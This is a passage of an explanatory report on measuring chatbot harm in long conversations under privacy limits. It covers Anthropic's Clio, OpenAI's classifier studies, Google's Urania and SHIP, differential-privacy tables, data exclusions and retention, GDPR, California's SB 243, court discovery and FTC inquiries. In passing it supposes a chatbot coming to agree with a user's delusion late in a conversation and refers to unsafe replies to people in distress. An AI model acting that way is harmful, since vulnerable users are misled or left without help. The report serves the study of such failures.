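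Alerts can also change what people write. A teenager whose father has received one may never mention self-harm to ChatGPT again, even if she is still harming herself. The share of flagged users would then fall because people were hiding self-harm, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement.

Changes to the chatbot's replies can have a similar effect. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to Common Sense Media's crisis prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. After the launch, only 13 percent did. A teenager who isn't asked may never write the answer that a classifier would have flagged.

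A developer can keep its figures interpretable by recording the time and turn number of every intervention, and by counting conversations it cut short separately from those that users ended. It can also delay low-stakes interventions, such as break reminders, for a random subset of users to see how conversations continue without them. Delaying an alert about a suicide plan for this purpose would be unethical.

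## How can conversations be analysed without people reading them?

The man who believed his neighbours' radio was giving him instructions probably wouldn't want a stranger to read his 80-turn conversation. A developer can still learn from it if a language model processes the text and analysts receive only results for large groups. Anthropic's Clio system works this way. The study by OpenAI and MIT used a simpler design, in which classifiers label the conversations and the researchers keep only the labels.

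### Clio, step by step

If the man had been talking to Claude and his conversation had been in Clio's sample, it would have gone through four steps in the 2024 design that Tamkin and colleagues describe.

1. Clio extracts attributes of the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code counts the turns, so the figure of 80 is exact. A small language model answers questions such as what the user wanted overall, in at most two sentences. Here it might write that the user asked for advice about conflicts at work.
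2. Clio groups similar conversations. It converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups. The man's conversation would probably join others about difficult colleagues.
3. A larger model describes each group. It receives 50 answers from inside the group and 50 from just outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
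4. The model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "advice on workplace conflicts" might sit under "career advice".

Analysts can then browse the groups and sort them by other facets, including the number of turns. They might learn that conversations about colleagues run longer than those about recipes, but they couldn't open the man's conversation or find out what he wrote at turn 71.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the small model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Second, Clio drops every group that falls below an aggregation threshold, which sets a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations because one person could have fifty similar conversations. Third, the model that describes the groups is also instructed to omit private information. Fourth, another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description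 still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover a business with 15 employees, so if the man named his small employer, one of these layers should remove the name.

Anthropic applies all four layers only when it uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, it runs a version without the threshold or the final check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can link those results to individual accounts.

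### How well Clio did in tests

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it scored 84 percent. In both tests, the researchers gave Clio the list of correct topics, so it only had to match its own small groups of chats to them. The topics in the first test averaged about 970 chats each, so the 94 percent doesn't show how well Clio finds rare topics.

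Staff also read 200 real conversations and compared them with Clio's summaries. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate, including 93 percent of those for the 100 conversations drawn at random. The main failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The random hundred probably included few long conversations. If five had been long and Clio had summarised all five badly, it could still have scored 95 percent. When a summary left something out, the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding doesn't cover statements that aren't requests, such as the man's remark about the radio.

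In the privacy test, a language model checked 5,000 real conversations, along with Clio's summaries and group descriptions of them. It found private information in about 10 percent of the conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. An 80-turn conversation of 20,000 words has roughly 27,000 tokens, so processing 100,000 of those would cost about $700 at the same prices. Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle to studying long conversations.

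### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same basic method as in 2024. A model answers questions about each conversation, and the system groups the open-ended answers, tallies the rest, and drops small groups. In the pilot, staff also checked every group description before the researchers received it.

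Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group "substantially". This should improve privacy, but it will remove more of the small groups that matter for studying rare failures.

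### Keeping only the labels

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used OpenAI's classifiers to make roughly 36 million classifications, and no person reviewed the conversations. A record of the man's conversation might show that he shared personal problems and sought support, and that the chatbot didn't use a pet name, but nobody could recover the story about the radio from that record.

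To save work, five broad classifiers first checked conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence. Each of the 20 more specific classifiers ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. Otherwise the specific label was automatically "no". This lowers the specific classifiers' recall, because they never ran on conversations that the related broad ones missed.

The labels stayed linked to internal user identifiers, so the researchers could follow power users for months and compare their labels with their survey answers. Clio's research results can't be used this way because they describe groups. But a record that an account shows signs of emotional dependence is sensitive even without the text, and someone with access to OpenAI's account data could in principle find out whose it is. The researchers say they didn't use the identifiers to add any other information about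 the users, but the link still exists, so this protection depends on people following a rule.

Labels also cover only the signs the researchers thought of in advance, while Clio can find a kind of conversation nobody was looking for if enough people have it.

### Why Clio offers no formal guarantee

Clio's protections depend mostly on language models following instructions. The threshold makes identifying someone harder but not impossible. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to give for rich written descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's alternative to Clio, adds that instructions may work with one model but fail with a later version.

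In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested attacks on a local copy of Clio and found that such layered protections can fail. They dispute that the Imperial College audit rules out these failures. Anthropic considers attacks of this kind possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Kairouz also worked on Urania, so he has an interest in the rival approach, but that doesn't make the test results wrong.

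### A private table of risk by conversation length

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data, or in many systems one conversation, can change the probability of any published result only slightly. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one conversation, *M* is the method of analysis and *S* is any set of possible results, then

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

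A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. With *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, including the man's conversation makes any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who studies the published table will therefore learn very little about whether his conversation was included.

For a table of counts, the developer can meet this guarantee by adding a random whole number to each count. If each conversation belongs to exactly one cell of the table, removing it changes one count by 1. Drawing each random number *x* with a probability proportional to *e*^(−*ε*|*x*|) is then enough. With *ε* = 0.5, this noise is from −6 to 6 about 96 percent of the time, no matter how large the true count is.

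In this invented example, a developer samples a million conversations from one week and counts those with an unsafe reply:

| Turns | Conversations | With an unsafe reply | True rate | Likely range of the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 900,000 | 900 | 0.1% | 0.099% to 0.101% |
| 11 to 50 | 95,000 | 285 | 0.3% | 0.294% to 0.306% |
| 51 to 200 | 4,900 | 49 | 1% | 0.88% to 1.12% |
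| More than 200 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0% to 9% |

(The ranges reflect noise of up to 6 in the number of conversations with an unsafe reply.)

The noise barely changes the figures for short conversations but makes the last row unreliable. If the random number there is 4, the table shows seven unsafe conversations, and the rate more than doubles. If it is −3, the table shows none, and the longest conversations look safe.

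The developer could merge the last two rows. The published rate for all conversations over 50 turns would then be between about 0.9 and 1.2 percent, but readers couldn't tell that the risk triples after turn 200. The developer could also collect twelve weeks of data before publishing. The last row would then have about 36 unsafe conversations out of 1,200, and with the same noise the published rate would be between 2.5 and 3.5 percent. More data would help even without the noise, because 3 cases in 100 are compatible with an underlying risk from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

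A table of flagged messages at every turn is harder to protect. The man's conversation could affect 80 cells, so with this method the noise in each cell would have to be 80 times as large. A developer can avoid most of this extra noise by recording only each conversation's length and the turn of its first flagged reply. These two numbers are enough to calculate per-turn risk, and each conversation adds only one entry to a table.

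The guarantee in this example also protects single conversations rather than people. If someone can have up to 20 conversations in the table, hiding that person's presence requires 20 times as much noise. The typical range would grow to about ±120, which would obscure the 49 unsafe conversations in the third row as well. The developer could instead include only one conversation per person but would lose most of what heavy users write. Liu and colleagues say that Urania also protects only single conversations, and they leave protecting whole users to future research.

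### What private summaries lose

Urania writes summaries of groups of conversations, using noise to protect privacy. It finds the group centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation in the remaining groups. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The privacy guarantee holds even if this model doesn't follow its instructions, because it never receives the conversations or their individual summaries.

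Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. They measured how many topics in summaries from a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Privacy setting | Topics that Urania also captured |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| Very low | 72% |
| Low | 46% |
| Medium | 27% |
| High | 8% |

Between the very low and high privacy settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Going from very low to low removed only 11 percent of the summaries but over a third of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Even the high setting gives fairly weak privacy protection, because its parts, including the keyword list, add up to an *ε* of 5, ten times the value in the table of risk by length.

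A language model that compared the summaries chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing between poor summaries. The comparison also doesn't penalise Urania for omitting topics. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), by Google researchers, nevertheless presents Urania as a tool for analysing text prompts.

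*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google method that publishes a table instead of descriptions. The method starts from the questions analysts want to answer and sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions. It then publishes an artificial table whose statistics closely match those of the real one. On WildChat, the other public collection, answers based on this table were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than answers based on the best competing private method. Because this comparison is only with other private methods, it doesn't show how much accuracy is still lost by protecting privacy.

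SHIP's design seems well suited to a table of risk by length, but each extra attribute makes the results noisier. Chen and colleagues divide the privacy budget for finding categories equally among the attributes and levels of detail. With ten attributes and three levels, each step gets a thirtieth of the budget and has about 5.5 times as much noise as it would with the whole budget. Rare categories can then fall below the privacy threshold. SHIP partly compensates by having a language model suggest categories that are probably missing. Chen and colleagues also report that questions about long sequences of changing topics remain difficult, which makes it harder to study when a conversation changed.

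### Why late failures disappear

Aggregation thresholds and noise affect small groups most, so they can obscure rare late-turn failures. Suppose an analyst has 250,000 conversations, as each outside team did in Anthropic's pilot. If one in a thousand passes 80 turns, 250 are long. If 4 percent of those contain an unsafe reply after turn 80, there are ten cases, which a threshold of 50 conversations would exclude from the results. The analyst would need 1.25 million conversations to expect 50 cases.

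Even 50 cases might not be enough, because Clio groups conversations by their main topic. If one late failure occurred in a conversation about work, another in one about a novel and a third in one about physics, each would join a large, harmless group whose description covers only what most of its conversations have in common. Analysts couldn't find these failures, even though the threshold wouldn't remove them.

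Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare patterns and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. So a developer's report that such a system found no group of dangerous late replies is weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic's safety team has better evidence because its version has no threshold, but outsiders don't get those results.

A threshold can also hide the risk figures for the longest conversations. If the developer in the earlier example hides every count below 50, the table loses its counts of unsafe conversations for both of the longer bands, and the published risk figures stop at turn 50. Readers may still be able to work out some of what was hidden. If the developer publishes the total of 1,237 unsafe conversations, anyone can subtract the 1,185 in the first two rows and find that the other two contain 52 between them. Anthropic acknowledges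 that people can sometimes recover hidden counts by elimination, but treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about a person, a small group or an organisation.

Summaries lose information before any threshold applies. A two-sentence summary of the man's 80-turn conversation may not mention the radio. If it does, it probably won't show that the radio first came up at turn 71, or whether the chatbot questioned the belief at turn 72 and began to agree with it at turn 78. A conversation that started with the radio and ended with advice about work could get the same summary.

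### What targeted classifiers can recover

A developer that knows what it is looking for can filter conversations before grouping them. For studies of harm, Anthropic recommends selecting the conversations with a separate classifier. Anthropic already did something similar with Clio in 2024, using a model to pick out conversations related to US politics and the election and then grouping only those.

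At the rates in the example above, 10 million conversations would include 10,000 that pass 80 turns, and 400 of those would have an unsafe late reply. Ordinary code can count turns, so the language model would need to process only the 10,000 long conversations. The input tokens would cost about $70 at the 2024 prices. If the classifier caught most of the 400, the developer could group them by how the chatbot failed, and several groups might be large enough to pass the threshold.

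Labelling each turn also shows where in a conversation a risk signal appears. If a classifier labels the man's messages one at a time, it records a flag at turn 71 without needing a summary. The developer can then count conversations by the turn of their first flag, grouping turns into bands wide enough to protect privacy.

The wording of the question given to the model strongly affects its answer. A model asked at which turn a conversation went wrong tends to name a turn even if nothing went wrong. Anthropic found that questions that force an answer make problems look more common and more serious than they are, so it advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable".

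Mistakes are also hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. In the pilot, the outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. WildChat is even less useful for checking late turns because most of its conversations are short. Checking whether a classifier works at turn 80 requires long conversations that people may read, such as logs donated by volunteers.

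## What do privacy rules and access limits keep out of the data?

Developers leave some conversations out of their samples before they apply any threshold or add any noise. For the Clio study, Tamkin and colleagues left out business plans, people who used Claude through Anthropic's developer interface (the API), and organisations with "zero retention" agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their conversations. Chatterji and colleagues studied only consumer plans, and left out banned accounts, people who weren't logged in, minors, deleted chats and users who had opted out of training.

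Neither study gives rates for the traffic it left out, so the directions in this table are inferences from who is likely to use each option.

| Traffic | Effect on estimated length | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans left out | Unknown | Probably too high for all traffic combined |
| API and zero-retention customers left out | Unknown | Unknown |
| Temporary chats left out | Probably too long | Probably too low |
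| Deleted chats left out | Unknown | Probably too low |
| Training opt-outs left out | Unknown | Probably too low |
| Logged-out use left out | Probably too long | Unknown |
| Banned accounts left out | Unknown | Probably too low |
| Second accounts counted as separate people | Each person's total looks too small | Share of users usually too low |

People are less likely to mention suicide on a work account than on a personal one, so a rate based only on consumer accounts probably overstates the risk across all traffic. The effect of excluding API traffic is harder to judge because other companies use the API for products ranging from coding tools to companion apps. Conversations on an app that offers lonely people a virtual girlfriend may be among the longest and riskiest, and neither study covers them.

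Companies choose to leave some of these gaps. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes an OpenAI policy that lets the company run automated classifiers on any business data, including to learn how people use its services. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues published none of those results.

Zero retention removes the text itself from the data. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI previewed a system for these customers, called Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?* says the system aims to detect harmful patterns across related interactions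 without showing staff the content. A system like this could in principle count long conversations before discarding their text.

People presumably choose temporary chats for subjects they want to hide. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says these chats don't appear in the user's history, and a user who leaves one without saving it can't reopen it from there. So these chats can't grow over weeks as an ordinary thread can. Chatterji and colleagues don't list temporary chats among their exclusions, so their sample may include some.

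Logged-out visitors probably ask quick questions, so leaving them out makes the average conversation look longer. But a teenager on a shared computer might stay logged out to ask about suicide. Leaving out banned accounts more clearly removes risky conversations. After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, any new sample drawn under the same rules would have left out that account's conversations about gun violence.

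Second accounts stay in the data but can distort rates when a developer counts each account as a user. Suppose 700 million people hold 800 million accounts, and 560,000 of those people show signs of psychosis or mania, each on only one account. The developer would report 0.07 percent of users, although the true share of people is 0.08 percent. Logged-out people are even harder to count. Chatterji and colleagues identify them by browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies midweek can be counted twice that week.

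Even a sampled conversation may be incomplete. When Tamkin and colleagues drew Claude's replies at random, they gave Clio the transcript only up to the sampled reply. If they had drawn one reply from the 80-turn conversation of the man with the radio, the transcript would have included turn 71 only one time in eight. They used this sampling method to compare languages and test privacy, but not for their general figures on how people use Claude.

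### What retention periods do to the study of months

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explain how long each company keeps consumer chats.

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT conversation | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted ChatGPT conversation | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions |
| Temporary ChatGPT conversation | Up to 30 days |
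| Deleted Claude conversation | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions |
| Claude conversation, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years in training data, without identifying details |
| Claude conversation flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for such a conversation | Up to 7 years |

Both companies can keep data longer for legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a deleted chat if it has already removed the identifying details and the link to the account. An analyst could still study turn 80 of that chat, but couldn't connect it to what the same person wrote a month later.

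If the widower who returns to one thread for twelve weeks never deletes it, an analyst can study the whole saved conversation. If he used a new temporary chat each week instead, OpenAI would have at most about the last four weeks of his chats at any time. An analyst might find that he was in distress in week 12 but couldn't tell whether he already was in week 1.

Deletion can also create a false trend. By December, users have had eleven months to delete conversations from January, but only a few weeks to delete those from November. If they tend to delete their most distressed conversations, January will look calmer than it was, and distress will seem to have risen during the year.

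Keeping flagged conversations for longer has a similar effect. Suppose Claude users have 1,000 conversations and Anthropic's systems flag 10. If users later delete half of the conversations, including five flagged ones that Anthropic keeps, 505 remain, and the flagged share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The flags mark breaches of the usage policy, so they may not cover distress at all.

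After a developer deletes the text of conversations, it can still count their saved risk scores, but nobody can run a better classifier on the text or check whether the old one missed cases. A developer can keep a history without storing anyone's text by counting conversations by length and risk every week and saving only the totals, but it couldn't recalculate the old totals if it changed its definition of distress.

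### Linking conversations to one person

How well researchers can follow someone over time depends on how the data identifies that person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies users by logins and cookies, with a larger release of WildChat, which has only a scrambled version of each internet address. The paper treats each WildChat address as a user but describes this as far less reliable than logins and cookies. A phone that moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network can be counted as two users, and everyone in a student residence can be counted as one.

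To remove shared networks, the researchers dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 of about 1.8 million addresses, but about a fifth of all conversations. Many of those conversations probably came from shared networks or automated programs, but the filter would also have removed a person who had 200 conversations from one address. Such heavy users matter most for studying risk that builds up. The remaining data average only 1.4 conversations per address.

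Logins would solve much of this problem, but they would reduce privacy more because they link a person's chats. One chat may mention a woman's town, another her job at a school, and a third her medication. Together these details might identify her, even though no single one does. A developer can reduce this risk by linking only turn counts and labels, and by replacing the random identifier that connects a user's chats every three months. Analysts could then study a decline over three months but not over a year.

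### What the law permits

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines health data in Article 4 as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal a person's health status. Article 9 makes health data a special category and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, and research and statistics that EU or national law provides for, with safeguards. A label such as "possible psychosis" on a named account would very likely count as health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

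Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, use no more than those purposes need, and not keep people identifiable for longer than necessary. It makes some allowance for research and statistics. Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, so a company can justify publishing a table of risk by conversation length much more easily than it can justify labelling people's conversations to produce it.

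Company policies also limit who can read chats and why. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors access consumer chats for four purposes: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. If clinicians wanted to read a sample of late turns to measure what a classifier misses, the purpose that fits best would be improving the models. They would have to skip everyone who had opted out, so they wouldn't know whether the classifier worked equally well for those users.

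### What California will require

California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, is a rare law that requires regular reports about chatbots and suicide. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027. As enacted, the law limits each report to three items:

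- how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its procedures for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user

The office must post data from the reports online. The reports will contain nothing about conversation length, because the law lets them include "only" the listed information. Operators will still have to measure time in some way, because the law also requires them to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use.

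The number of referrals alone is also a poor measure of danger. Two operators might each report 100,000 referrals when one has a million users and the other has a hundred million. The number can rise, too, because a chatbot has started offering hotline numbers to people who don't need them.

An earlier version of the California law would have produced more useful data. It required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. Independent auditors would also have checked the platforms regularly, and operators would have published summaries, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped both counts and the audits. It still requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to report the result.

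### What courts have opened up

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a copyright dispute. *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs, who accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission, wanted conversations that might contain copied text. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise delete and store them separately, even if users or privacy laws required it to delete them (Katten, *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over deletion.

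The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million without identifying details, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then argued that it should search the sample itself and produce conversations from that search. In January 2026, a district judge rejected this and upheld the order to hand over the whole sample (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied, under tight access controls.

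If one conversation in a thousand passes 80 turns, the sample contains about 20,000 that do. These would be very useful for studying late turns, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have the sample for a copyright case. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they end before the months when the Raine family says Adam's messages about self-harm increased.

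The product liability cases against OpenAI may reveal more about late turns, because where warning signs appeared in a conversation could bear directly on those cases. However, a court could keep such records confidential.

Courts and police also obtain individual chats. A *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Such chats can give a detailed record of what happened to one person, but they become public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong.

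### Regulators and researchers

The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies make money from engagement and what they do to limit harm to children. The seven include OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, but not Anthropic. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose.

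As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that in January 2026, a lawyer at the firm that had represented a bereaved mother against Character.AI filed a freedom-of-information request for the agency's records on AI and harm to children. The FTC has also confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that this investigation concerns the risks of increasingly autonomous AI systems.

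Researchers depend largely on what companies or users give them. In its pilot, Anthropic gave three outside groups summaries of Claude conversations, but it chose the groups and ran the system. Other researchers use chats that volunteers donated. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Replika and Character.AI, whose data its researchers call "otherwise inaccessible". They kept only 145 after removing chats that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The remaining transcripts may suit a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but they can't show what share of conversations are long, because the researchers removed short ones and the donors chose what to share.

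### Is privacy the real reason for the gaps?

The case for keeping chats nearly confidential is strong because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the law should protect sensitive chats much as it protects conversations with doctors, but it mostly doesn't. In February 2026, a US judge refused to shield an executive's conversations with Claude from prosecutors, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer.

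Users also object when companies keep or share more than they expected. VentureBeat reported that some ChatGPT users were angry to learn in 2025 that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If people expect strangers to read their chats, some may stop mentioning suicide, which would make them harder to help and the data less accurate.

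OpenAI doesn't always put privacy first. In August 2026 it asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had agreed to policies under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. Collecting less would protect users, but it would make risk that builds up over months harder to study.

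The stronger criticism is that companies publish figures selectively. OpenAI has reported improvements in ChatGPT's replies without the starting rates, and the average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT without the full distribution. Privacy can't explain either omission, since hospitals publish infection rates while keeping patients' records confidential.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers also face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when publication would be in the public interest, because rivals could use the data to learn about a developer's users. Security is sometimes a third reason. Anthropic won't say how many groups Clio forms, because abusers could use the number to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Neither competition nor security is a strong reason to withhold a table of how often a chatbot fails people in distress, though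 a company might still fear bad publicity.

A developer could publish these figures without exposing anyone:

- the number of conversations and turns in each band of length
- the classifier's precision and recall in each band, with the number of items that reviewers checked
- the starting rate behind every reported improvement
- the number of conversations that each exclusion removed

A developer can publish a classifier's error rates without revealing information about users, as long as it publishes no examples. It can also safely publish the number of conversations of each length if it merges the smallest bands or adds noise to their counts.

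Readers could judge how wrong an estimate might be if they knew how many conversations were excluded. Suppose a developer finds unsafe replies in 0.1 percent of the conversations it studied, and the excluded ones are three times as likely to contain them. The true rate is 0.104 percent if the exclusions removed 2 percent of all conversations, a negligible difference, but 0.16 percent if they removed 30 percent.
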